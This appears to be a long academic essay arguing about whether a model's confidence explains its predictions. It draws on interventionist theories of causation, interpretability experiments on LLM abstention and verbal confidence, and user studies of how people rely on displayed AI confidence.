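Different kinds of model confidence resemble different theories of human confidence. Softmax confidence is like the first-order theory, since the same scores determine both the confidence and the label. A separate estimator that judges whether another program's translation is good is almost exactly like the second-order theory. Language models' verbal confidence could resemble either. The parallel with people therefore doesn't support a general conclusion about "the model's confidence".

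### Mistaken explanations and overconfident doctors

People may be wrong even when they sincerely say that their confidence led them to act. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice.

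Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior using general ideas about what makes people do things, much as an onlooker would. "I chose it because I was confident" could easily be an explanation of this kind. People generally expect confident people to act decisively, so someone who acted decisively might infer that they were confident. Although the experiment doesn't show that this happens with confidence in particular, it does show that the first premise of Dorsch and Moll's argument, that people ordinarily give such explanations, isn't enough to establish the second, that the explanations are true.

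*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* argues that demands for explainable AI hold machines to a higher standard than people, and reviews evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent too. This is a good argument against requiring perfect explanations from machines, but it doesn't make a doubtful kind of explanation more likely to be true. Human explanations can also commit the speaker in a way that a model's report of 90% confidence does not. A doctor who tells her colleagues that she prescribed a drug because she was confident has given them something to hold her to, and she may take care to live up to it next time.

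Doctors are also a questionable model for reported confidence because their own confidence is often badly calibrated. Researchers gave 118 general internists in the US four written cases to diagnose, two easier and two harder. The information came in four stages, from the patient's history to a definitive test. The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones, while their average confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If we treat 6.4 as 64%, they were overconfident by almost 60 percentage points on the harder cases.

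*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021) reports an experiment with doctors training in internal medicine. Differences in average accuracy accounted for only about 3% of the differences in average confidence, so knowing which of two doctors was more confident would have been almost no help in telling which was more often right.

The study of internists also supports Dorsch and Moll in one respect, because more confident doctors requested fewer additional tests. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if confidence affects whether doctors stop investigating. Their confidence may therefore help to explain what they did, even though it was poor evidence that they were right. By contrast, recalibrating a model with temperature scaling can make its confidence much better evidence that its label is right without changing anything that led to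 the label.

### Whether "confident" describes a state of mind

Dorsch and Moll reject the idea that designers should make systems seem human to win people's trust. They worry that this might exploit people's tendency to trust whatever looks and talks like them, and lead users to credit machines with abilities the machines don't have. Yet their own explanation, that the model made its prediction "because it was confident", sounds like something we would say about a person.

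They could reply that their definition of model confidence doesn't attribute a state of mind to the model. They define it as a reliability score, which a classifier can compute without believing or feeling anything. But this weakens the comparison with the doctor, because her confidence explains the treatment by being a belief that she acts on. If the model's confidence is only a number, we need another account of how it explains the prediction.

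They could also call the confidence part of a useful fiction, which is how they already describe the partnership between user and system. Such a fiction can help with design, since thinking of a system as a colleague might remind its designers that users will want to know how sure it is. But a statement can be true in a fiction without being true. Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street in the stories, but this doesn't explain anything about the street's real residents. Likewise, if the model is confident only in the fiction, its confidence doesn't explain why it actually made the prediction.

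If we replace "confident" with a more neutral word, the original sentence becomes "The model predicted 'over $50,000' because it gave 'over $50,000' a probability of 90%", which sounds much less like an explanation. The housing office example sounds just as good after the same change: "The system recommended asking for a payslip because the model gave a 90% probability that he earns over $50,000." That example doesn't require the model to have a mind, whereas the footnote seems to get much of its appeal from the way we use "confident" about people.

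Some philosophers would hesitate to call these descriptions fictional. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we should decide whether a system has free will by asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view it as an agent that can choose between alternatives. One could apply a similar test to confidence. The income classifier would probably fail it, because a formula and eight facts about a person are enough to predict everything it does. A system that plans long tasks and asks for help when it gets stuck would be more likely to pass.

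### Whether AI systems have reasons

Another defense of the parallel is that systems can have reasons of their own. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons and reasoning. They begin by observing that people use these systems because they perform so well. One could develop this by saying that a hiring system can't reliably find good applicants unless it responds to things that make applicants good, such as relevant experience. When a manager responds to experience, we say it was one of her reasons, and it might seem arbitrary not to say the same of a system that does so equally well. But performing well can't be enough by itself, since a thermometer also works well and nobody thinks it has reasons.

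Schmidt takes this position even though she is skeptical about machine minds. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen, 2025), she says that existing systems at most simulate mental abilities. She also thinks they probably lack "two-way powers", which are abilities that one can use or not use at a given moment. For example, a person in front of an open fridge can reach for the apple juice or decide not to, whereas a fragile glass breaks whenever something hits it hard enough.

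If, however, Schmidt and her colleagues are right that systems have reasons, the income model's reasons would presumably be things like the man's executive job, and not its confidence, which is not a reason on the account that Schmidt, Baum and their co-authors gave in the paper about Herbert and April. The parallel with people would then hold, but it would favor a different answer from the footnote's. People cite the facts when asked why they believe something, so a system that explained itself as people do would cite the job. Explanations that follow Dorsch and Moll's template cite such a fact in the "because P" clause.

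Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects even this much. On one family of theories, people's reasons are causes or dispositions that involve taking something to count in favor of an action. Graff thinks it is unclear how a neural network's internal states could amount to that. On the other main family, giving someone's reasons means showing what seemed good about the decision from their point of view, and whoever gives the reasons should then be able to answer further questions about why those things mattered. A doctor can explain why a shadow on an X-ray suggests pneumonia, but a chart showing that "executive" raised the prediction doesn't show why an executive job should count.

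Savulescu, Babic and Cohen make a related criticism of methods that explain a model's output after the fact. They think an effective explanation should provide motivating reasons, but they think these methods provide normative reasons at most. Confidence fits this description, since a calibrated 90% is a normative reason to believe the prediction but not a reason the model made it.

Graff warns that talking about an AI system's reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely too much on the system, and recommends thinking of explanations of AI as causal instead. Confidence could then still explain an output it helped cause, such as the request for a payslip. But the evidence would have to come from how the system works, not from how doctors talk about their decisions.

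## Whether confidence makes a difference to what a model does

If a model's confidence helps to cause an output, then changing the confidence should change the output. The philosopher James Woodward built a general theory of explanation on this idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003). In his theory, a factor helps to explain an outcome if changing the factor from outside would change the outcome, provided the change doesn't affect the outcome by some other route. A barometer's needle usually falls before a storm, but pushing it down with a finger doesn't bring rain, so the needle doesn't help to explain the storm. Lowering the air pressure would move the needle and might also bring rain, so the air pressure does help to explain the storm.

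The test suits computer models well, because researchers can change almost anything inside them and run them again.

### Rescaling the scores

The executive's 90% came from scores of 2.2 for "over $50,000" and 0 for "under $50,000". Temperature scaling changes the confidence by first dividing every score by the same positive number $T$, called the temperature:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

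Dividing the model's scores by a temperature of 2 gives 1.1 and 0, and a confidence of 75%. A temperature of 4 gives 0.55 and 0, and the confidence drops to 63%. The label is "over $50,000" every time. No temperature could change it, because dividing both scores by the same positive number never changes which is larger.

Designers routinely rescale confidence like this. They run the model on cases with known answers that were not in its training data, and choose the temperature at which its confidence best matches its accuracy. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this for four language models and needed temperatures ranging from 4.1 for GPT-4o to 29.3 for DeepSeek. If a model scores one of two options 32 points higher than the other, softmax alone gives a confidence of practically 100%. Dividing the scores by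 29.3 first lowers the confidence to 75% but doesn't change which option the model prefers.

The exception is a language model that samples its tokens from their probabilities, because its confidence then affects how often it produces each token. With scores of 2.2 for "over" and 0 for "under", it would produce "over" about nine times in ten at a temperature of 1, and about three times in four at a temperature of 2. Most of the experiments below avoid this by making the model always take the most probable token.

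Examples with more than two labels show even more clearly that a label doesn't need any particular level of confidence to win. Suppose the income model chose among "under $30,000", "$30,000 to $50,000" and "over $50,000", and gave them 25%, 35% and 40%. It would predict "over $50,000" with only 40% confidence. If ten points moved from the lowest bracket to the middle one, the middle bracket would win with 45%, even though "over $50,000" still had 40%.

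### Changing the gap instead

Defenders of Dorsch and Moll have a good reply to the rescaling argument. They can say that the model's real confidence is the gap between the scores before they are divided, so dividing them changes only the reported confidence. Changing that gap can flip the label. If the score for "over" fell from 2.2 to −0.2 while the score for "under" stayed at 0, the model would predict "under $50,000" with 55% confidence.

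Woodward would probably accept this as a fair way to change the confidence. In later work on higher-level causes, he argued that when we change something that consists in more basic facts, we don't have to hold those facts fixed.

The reply is right that the gap affects the label. But the label depends only on the gap's direction, meaning which score is higher, and the confidence gives only its size. Shrinking the gap from 2.2 to 0.2 lowers the confidence from 90% to 55% without changing the label. If the two original scores swap places, the label changes to "under $50,000" and the confidence stays at 90%.

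The defender could instead cite the probability of "over $50,000", which reflects both how confident the model is and which label it favors. That probability is 90% before the swap and 10% after it, and the predicted label changes whenever it crosses 50%. This passes Woodward's test, but the circularity objection applies again, because with two labels, giving "over $50,000" a probability above 50% is the same as predicting it.

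### Adding a threshold

Suppose again that the system withholds any prediction with a confidence below 80%, which researchers call abstention. Dividing the scores by 2 doesn't change the label, but it lowers the confidence below 80%, so the user no longer sees a prediction.

| Change to the scores | Confidence | Label | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2.2 and 0) | 90% | Over $50,000 | Yes |
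| Divide by 2 | 75% | Over $50,000 | No |
| Divide by 4 | 63% | Over $50,000 | No |
| Shrink the gap to 0.2 | 55% | Over $50,000 | No |
| Swap the two scores | 90% | Under $50,000 | Yes |

In the last two columns of the table, the confidence alone determines whether the user sees a prediction, but it has no effect on the label.

In this system, the program compares the reported percentage with 80% and acts on the result, so the percentage is a cause of what it does, whether or not the "real" confidence is the gap behind it. The threshold is part of the explanation too. A confidence of 80% corresponds to a gap of about 1.39, and halving that gap gives a confidence of about 67%. If a designer divided all the scores by 2 and lowered the threshold from 80% to about 67%, users would therefore see the same predictions as before. A full answer to "Why did the system give a prediction for this man?"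 would mention both the 90% confidence and the 80% threshold.

### Second models and votes

Suppose the 90% confidence for the executive comes from a separate estimator. Retraining the estimator, or replacing its output with 10%, would not change the income model's prediction of "over $50,000", because the model makes that prediction before the estimator runs. This confidence fails the test more clearly than softmax confidence does, because a defender cannot cite a score gap that determines both the confidence and the label.

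The estimate can still matter if the system acts on it. A translation service might produce five translations of a sentence and show the one that its quality estimator rates highest. Confidence then helps to explain why the user saw one translation and not another, because different ratings could have changed which one was shown. The explanation depends on how the ratings compare. A translation rated 90% is shown if the other four are rated lower, but not if one of them is rated 95%.

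An ensemble's vote share can't be rescaled without changing the votes. If 90 of 100 models vote for "over $50,000", changing that share means changing what some of the models predict, and if 41 of the 90 switched, the label would flip. The votes are also separate events that happen before the count, so citing them isn't circular the way citing a softmax probability is.

This makes an ensemble the most favorable case for Dorsch and Moll among ordinary classifiers. But the label still depends on which side had the majority. If ten models had switched sides, the confidence would have been 80% and the label would have been the same. Similarly, a candidate who gets 90% of the vote wins because most people voted for her, and the 40 points above 50% show how secure her win was.

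### When language models decline to answer

In the income system, a programmer wrote the rule about 80%. Language models sometimes decline to answer even when no one has written such a rule, and Kumaran and colleagues ran experiments in four phases to test whether confidence drives this too.

In phase one, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B each answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, and could not decline to answer. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option, after temperature scaling. In a separate run, they showed the model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step verbal scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

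In phase two, GPT-4o was given the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. It was told that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of all the questions in phase one. A ten-point drop in its phase-one confidence went with a rise of about 12 points in its chance of abstaining. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, subject, wording or similarity to Wikipedia text did.

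Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, which they call its implicit threshold. The threshold was about 74% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemma. These estimates are not very exact. A simpler calculation in the paper's supplement, which uses confidence alone, gives a threshold of about 56% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's abstention rate also changed gradually as confidence rose, without a sharp cutoff like the one in the income system.

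The results of phase two are correlations, so something else could have made Gemma both less confident and less likely to answer. In phase three, the researchers therefore changed Gemma's internal state directly, using a technique called activation steering. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and separately over 25 on which it barely did, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to Gemma's state should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident.

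On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Without any push, it abstained about 28% of the time. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of this effect passed through intermediate steps. They attributed 67.1% to probability moving from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

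The swing from 66.5% to 7.0% is large, but its cause is less clear. The researchers defined high and low confidence by the margin between Gemma's best answer and option five, the abstention option. Steering may therefore have acted partly on a tendency to choose option five, regardless of Gemma's confidence in its answer. The mediation result has a similar weakness. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option five was more probable than each of the other four. The finding that steering reduces abstention by moving probability away from option five is therefore close to a finding that steering reduces abstention by making it less likely.

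Phase four avoids this problem by changing the threshold instead. The researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than *T*% confident, and varied *T* from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Abstention rose with *T*, and the confidence from phase one still predicted which questions each model would abstain on. In GPT-4o, the threshold and the confidence had about equally large effects. GPT-4o was also very cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. DeepSeek followed the instructions more closely, abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 76%. Gemma barely responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

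The four phases are good evidence that something like confidence affects whether these models answer. Phase four provides cleaner evidence than the steering does, although it changed the rule and not the confidence. The evidence is also limited to models that abstain fairly often. The researchers tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.

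In all four models, verbal confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers had taken the token probabilities into account, although it was worse than those probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The two measures were only weakly to moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. The stated number can't have caused the abstentions, because the models produced it in a separate run and it wasn't in their input when they either answered or abstained. At most, the cause was something inside the model that the number reflects.

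None of these results concern the choice among the four real answers. The researchers selected the questions for steering so that Gemma had chosen each of the four positions about equally often, which keeps the steering from favoring any one of them. If GPT-4o was 90% confident, that may well help explain why it answered a question instead of declining, but these experiments give no reason to think that its confidence helps explain why it chose the second option and not the third.

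### How a model arrives at its verbal confidence

A language model might work out its verbal confidence only when asked, or it might evaluate every answer automatically and look up the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence for the second possibility, mainly in Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions.

Gemma's prompt contained a question, the answer it had given earlier, a line break, and then a request to rate its confidence. A language model processes text from left to right, so its state at the line break can depend on the question and answer but not on the request. If changing that state changes the reported confidence, Gemma must have evaluated the answer before it processed the request.

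The researchers changed that state in several ways:

- Steering it towards high or low confidence raised or lowered the rating that Gemma went on to give. This worked best in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the very next token had no effect.
- Replacing the answer with meaningless averages made the confidence collapse to the lowest level. Restoring the original state at the line break alone, in layer 25, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token recovered nothing.
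- Transplanting the state from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence lowered the rating, although the question and answer on the page were the same as before. Transplants between two questions with similar confidence did not shift the rating in this way.
- Preventing the position that produces the rating from reading the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases. Preventing it from reading the question and answer directly changed only about 10%, no more than a control did.

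The last result came from a shortened prompt. With the full instructions, blocking the direct path from the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the many tokens in between. The recovery was also only 24.3%, so the line break is probably one of several places where Gemma stores its evaluation. The researchers found a similar pattern in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, transplants at the line break also changed the confidence, but erasing the state there did not, apparently because traces of the evaluation were spread throughout the written reasoning.

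They also steered, restored and erased the state at the position just before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first token. None of these changes affected verbal confidence, though they should have if it were a readout of whatever produced the answer. The answer's token probabilities also explained little of the variation in verbal confidence. Six summaries of them together accounted for 10%, and the state at the line break accounted for a further 38%.

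Researchers repeatedly changed Gemma's confidence without changing its answer, but this doesn't show that verbal confidence fails Woodward's test, because the answer was already part of the text given to the model and could not have changed. A better argument that confidence doesn't explain the answer is that the evaluation these experiments located forms only after the answer, and an event can't be explained by something that happens after it. The evaluation could explain what the model does next, such as keeping the answer or withdrawing it.

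The later evaluation might echo an earlier one that did influence the answer. In the abstention study, Gemma's internal state just before it chose an option could predict 39% of the variation in its later verbal confidence. Those were multiple-choice questions, so Gemma had already read the possible answers. With open questions, the figure was only about 20%, compared with about 75% at the line break. But finding a signal in a model's internal state doesn't show that the model uses it, as the results of steering just before the answer illustrate.

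### Confidence before and after reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning before answering can state a confidence at either end. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that these are estimates of different things. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning, $\hat{y}$ the answer, and $c=1$ mean that the answer is correct. The two estimates are

$$p_{\text{before}}=P(c=1\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{after}}=P(c=1\mid x,z,\hat{y})$$

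Before reasoning, the model can estimate only how likely it is to solve a question of this kind, but afterwards it can estimate whether its answer is right.

CALIBER is a training method that asks a model for its confidence twice in each attempt, once early and once later, and rewards the two reports differently. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right six times. CALIBER rewards an early confidence close to 75% on all eight attempts. It rewards a later confidence close to 100% on the six correct attempts and close to 0% on the two wrong ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a set of maths problems, this cut the expected calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best method that asked for confidence only once.

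This distinction makes it hard to explain an answer by the model's confidence in it. The early confidence comes soon enough to affect the answer, but it is only an estimate of the model's chance of solving the problem. An estimate of 75% would have been the same whether the model went on to answer 12 or 15. The later confidence is about the particular answer, but it comes too late to have produced it.

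The early confidence could still explain why a system gives a problem more time or passes it to a stronger model, if the system does so whenever the figure is below 50%. The figure could also affect the answer indirectly, since a model that has just written "30%" reads that number as it reasons and might check its work more carefully. One could test this by changing the number to 90% and seeing whether the answer changes. CALIBER aims to make the figures accurate, so it leaves that question open.

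### Giving up a first answer

A model's confidence in its first answer comes before any revision of that answer, so it may help to explain the revision. For example, a model might reach 12, doubt it, start again and end up with 15. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple version of this. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and gave its verbal confidence. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

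Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it gave a new one 97% of the time, compared with 27% when it had endorsed the wrong answer. Its verbal confidence was lowest for the wrong answers it rejected. When the researchers scrambled the answer, Gemma lost nearly all its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original state only at the line break after the answer brought back about 74% of that ability.

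However, verbal confidence barely predicted whether the new answer would be right. It scored 0.524 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The state at the line break scored slightly higher, at 0.614. Whether or not Gemma had detected its error, its replacement for a wrong answer was correct only about a third of the time.

This is the closest the evidence comes to supporting the footnote's claim as an explanation of which answer a model gives. Low confidence in 12 may help explain why the final answer was not 12, but it doesn't explain why the model settled on 15 rather than 14. This explanation also differs from the footnote's example, which explains an answer by the model's high confidence in it, not by low confidence in an answer the model abandoned.

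### Newer models

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) extended the work on abstention to eight models, including Gemma 4 31B and four reasoning models: Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, it decided whether to give that answer to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the stated confidence predicted this decision with how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

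Kumaran found that a model's verbal confidence predicted whether it would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. On a scale from 0.5 to 1, the average difference was 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, and it was about as large in reasoning models as in the others. The models' token probabilities showed no such difference. In the models that did not write out their reasoning, Kumaran also removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but no longer predicted whether the answer was correct.

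Gemma 4's internal state showed the same split. Right after the answer, and before any mention of abstaining, it predicted whether the model would later abstain with a score of 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with only 0.66. Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 in a direction linked to its verbal confidence but not to its token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. This is a better test than the earlier steering of Gemma 3, because Kumaran found the direction from confidence ratings that Gemma 4 gave before abstaining was an option. But it covers only one model, and the evidence for the four reasoning models is only predictive.

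If Kumaran is right, a verbal confidence of 90% means something closer to "ready to stand by this answer" than to "90% likely to be right". That would make it a better explanation of why the model gave an answer but a worse reason to believe the answer, which are the two roles Dorsch and Moll give to confidence.

Kumaran thinks that a model's stated confidence and its decision to answer or abstain both reflect an internal state, much as a barometer reading and a storm both reflect air pressure. On this view, the stated number doesn't cause the decision. But software built around the model can act on the number. If a hospital's software holds back every answer with a stated confidence below 80%, the number determines which answers the doctor sees.

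## What happens when decision-makers are shown confidence

A person who sees "90% confident" has to decide how to interpret it, whereas software that acts on a confidence follows a fixed rule. Dorsch and Moll treat experiments on how people do this as evidence for their theory. They also propose that we can and should judge an explanation for decision-makers by its effect on appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. If that principle is correct, confidence might count as a good explanation because of its effect on people's reliance, regardless of how it relates to the model's label.

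### The income experiment

Dorsch and Moll rely most on the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted incomes with a model's help. Each profile also showed how many out of ten people with each characteristic earned over $50,000, so that participants would have some of an expert's knowledge. For the 50-year-old executive, the figure was 5 for his occupation and 2 for his ten years of education.

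Participants practiced on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. In each case, they made their own prediction, saw some information from the model, and then chose between their prediction and the model's. A correct final answer earned five cents and a wrong one cost two. Half the participants saw the model's confidence. Separately, half saw the model's prediction, while the rest had to decide whether to rely on the model without seeing it.

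People who saw the model's confidence chose its prediction more often, mainly when the confidence was above 80%. Below 80%, seeing the confidence made little difference, although people seemed slightly less willing to follow the model when its confidence was under 60%. People who did not see the confidence relied on the model about equally at every level. Showing it therefore helped people distinguish the model's stronger predictions from its weaker ones.

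Showing participants the model's confidence did not make their final answers more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model 75%. When the model was very confident, participants mostly agreed with it already. Suppose someone disagrees with the model in 10 out of 100 such cases, and seeing the confidence makes her switch in five of them instead of three. Even if both extra switches correct a mistake, her accuracy rises by only two points. When the model was unsure, participants disagreed with it more often, but they were still less accurate than the model, so overruling it did not help.

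In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed feature-importance charts to nine new participants and compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment. The charts had no detectable effect on how often people switched to the model's prediction, but people who saw the model's confidence switched significantly more often than those who saw the charts. The study's design treats confidence and explanations as different kinds of information, but nobody saw both, so the study cannot show whether confidence adds anything to an explanation.

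Dorsch and Moll credit part of this advantage to showing participants the confidence as a sentence. But no group saw it in another form, such as a dial, so the experiment does not show that the sentence made the difference. The sentence gave the model's success rate on similar individuals, which sounds much more like a track record than a reason for the prediction.

### Anchoring and overreliance

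Dorsch and Moll acknowledge that people might rely on confidence too much, and cite two further studies on this risk. Neither fits their description.

They report that showing a model's confidence made people who knew little about the subject too ready to endorse its predictions, a bias called anchoring. They cite an experiment in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020), in which 36 people helped train a model by judging whether individuals earned more than $80,000. One group saw only the individuals' profiles, a second also saw the model's predictions, and a third saw the predictions with a feature-importance chart. No group saw the model's confidence, so something else must have caused the anchoring.

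Ghai and colleagues attribute it to the charts. The charts helped people who had done well in practice judge incomes more accurately than predictions alone did, but people who had done badly became less accurate with the charts and agreed more often with the model when it was wrong. These results are tentative because each group had only 12 people. If they hold up, they support Dorsch and Moll's criticism of feature-importance charts, but they are not evidence for or against the claim that confidence causes anchoring.

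The second study is *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023). Dorsch and Moll take it to show that people rely too much on confidence only when it appears without reasoning for the prediction. They therefore recommend pairing confidence with further explanations, or withholding it until people have made their own predictions.

The experiment involved 289 people and a model that was right in 70% of the cases they saw. People working alone were right 72.1% of the time. Those who saw the model's predictions and its well-calibrated confidence were right 72.0% of the time. Their answers matched the model's more often than those of people working alone, both when the model was right and when it was wrong, so the benefits and harms cancelled out.

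Three other groups did better, with accuracies between 75.4% and 76.7%. In each, the system estimated both the model's chance of being right and the participant's. To estimate the participant's, it derived a set of rules from their first 20 predictions and let them correct the rules. For each new case, it applied the rules to ten similar people whose incomes were known and counted how often the rules gave the right answer.

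One group saw both estimates side by side. When the system estimated that the participant was more likely to be right than the model, participants in a second group had to make their own prediction before seeing the model's. A third group always saw a feature-importance explanation, but saw the model's prediction only when the system estimated that the model was more likely to be right.

Ma and colleagues describe no group that received both the model's confidence and reasons for its prediction. Dorsch and Moll's advice to combine the two may be sound, but this experiment did not test it. The experiment better supports their advice about timing. It also better supports an idea missing from their template, that people may need to know how reliable they are themselves, because a model's 70% confidence is a reason to follow it only if their own chance of being right is lower.

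### When the confidence is misleading

Zhang and Ma's experiments used well-calibrated models, but *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) studied confidence that could mislead. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After trying a puzzle alone, participants saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system, with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted both the answers and the confidence levels. Half of the scripted answers were right, whereas people working unaided in a pilot study got about 26% right.

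On eight puzzles, the advice was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and it improved accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven others, it was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, and it improved accuracy by only two percentage points. The remaining five had medium confidence. People tended to follow high-confidence advice and reject low-confidence advice, whether or not it was right.

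Fregosi and colleagues call the first eight cases "calibrated", but high confidence in those cases always meant that the answer was right. A calibrated system would normally get about one answer in ten wrong at 90% confidence. The 20-point gain therefore overstates what people could expect from ordinary calibrated confidence. Over the whole session, high or low confidence correctly indicated whether the answer was right on only 8 of 15 puzzles, so it was barely informative, but it still influenced people.

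Feedback can help people correct how they interpret a model's confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of colored dots, followed by an AI system's answer about which color had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the answer was correct and immediately learned whether they were right. The colors actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence meant.

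The system was overconfident for one group of participants, underconfident for a second, and more likely to be right when its confidence was *low* for a third. A fourth group saw confidence with none of these distortions. The table shows how often participants judged the system's answers correctly in the first ten and last ten of 50 rounds.

| Confidence | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
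| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple formula. If the system reports confidence $c$, a person believes that its answer is right with probability $v$, where

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is how much the person trusts the system in general, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to its reported confidence. Their starting values averaged about 0.60 and 0.69, respectively, so people initially thought the system was about 65% likely to be right when it reported 50% confidence, and about 29% likely when it reported 10%.

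After each answer, people adjust both values in proportion to the error in their estimate. Suppose the system reports 50% confidence, someone gives it a 65% chance of being right, and its answer is wrong. If the person's learning rate is 0.2, $b$ falls by 0.2 × 0.65, from 0.60 to 0.47. The next time the system reports 50%, they give it about a 62% chance. When confidence is reversed, people have to lower $w$ below zero, so that they trust an answer less when the reported confidence is higher. Many could not do this. In the reversed group, 44% of participants failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

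These conditions favored learning. Participants found out immediately whether each answer was right, and someone who understood the pattern perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. A social worker who decides not to investigate a family may wait months to learn whether that was a mistake, or never find out.

Less drastic miscalibration may have little effect on what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 people the forecast probability of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In a second experiment, 175 people played loan officers and saw the probability that each borrower would repay. Calibrating the rain model cut its expected calibration error from about 9 percentage points to less than 1, and the loan model improved by a similar factor. But people's stated trust did not change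 significantly, and their decisions tracked the predictions about as closely as before.

This is consistent with the logic puzzle results. Fregosi and colleagues attached high confidence to wrong answers and low confidence to right ones, but Nizri and colleagues' calibration method never reverses the order of two predictions. Someone who cancels more readily as the reported chance of rain rises would therefore behave much the same with calibrated or uncalibrated forecasts.

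Nizri and colleagues did change people's behavior by distorting the calibrated figures. Psychologists have found that people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, a system can report 90% when the calibrated figure is 80%. In both experiments, people's decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely with this correction than with calibration alone. This doesn't show that the decisions were better, and the trust people reported again stayed about the same.

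### Confidence compared with explanations

Most of these experiments showed people a model's confidence without an explanation. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organized a quiz tournament in which people saw both. Across 24 games, 23 experienced quiz players worked in teams with 16 AI systems. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two systems, each with a confidence and a short explanation, before making a final choice.

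One question was to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly said nitrogen. One system used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence. The other answered "nitrogen" with 87% confidence and a clear explanation. The team kept its answer, but would have switched to carbon if it had followed the answer with higher confidence.

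One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what teams cited when they revised their answers. Teams cited agreement between the systems in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, explanations in 4.4%, and confidence in only 2.2%. When they relied on confidence, they were right 52.3% of the time, though that figure is based on few decisions. The systems' builders had calculated confidence in different ways, so 93% from one system and 87% from another were not directly comparable.

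Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question seemed more useful. Teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when they saw such an explanation. In one case, a team abandoned an answer that one system gave with 95% confidence and switched to another system's correct answer, given with 80% confidence, because the second system's explanation cited the wording of the question.

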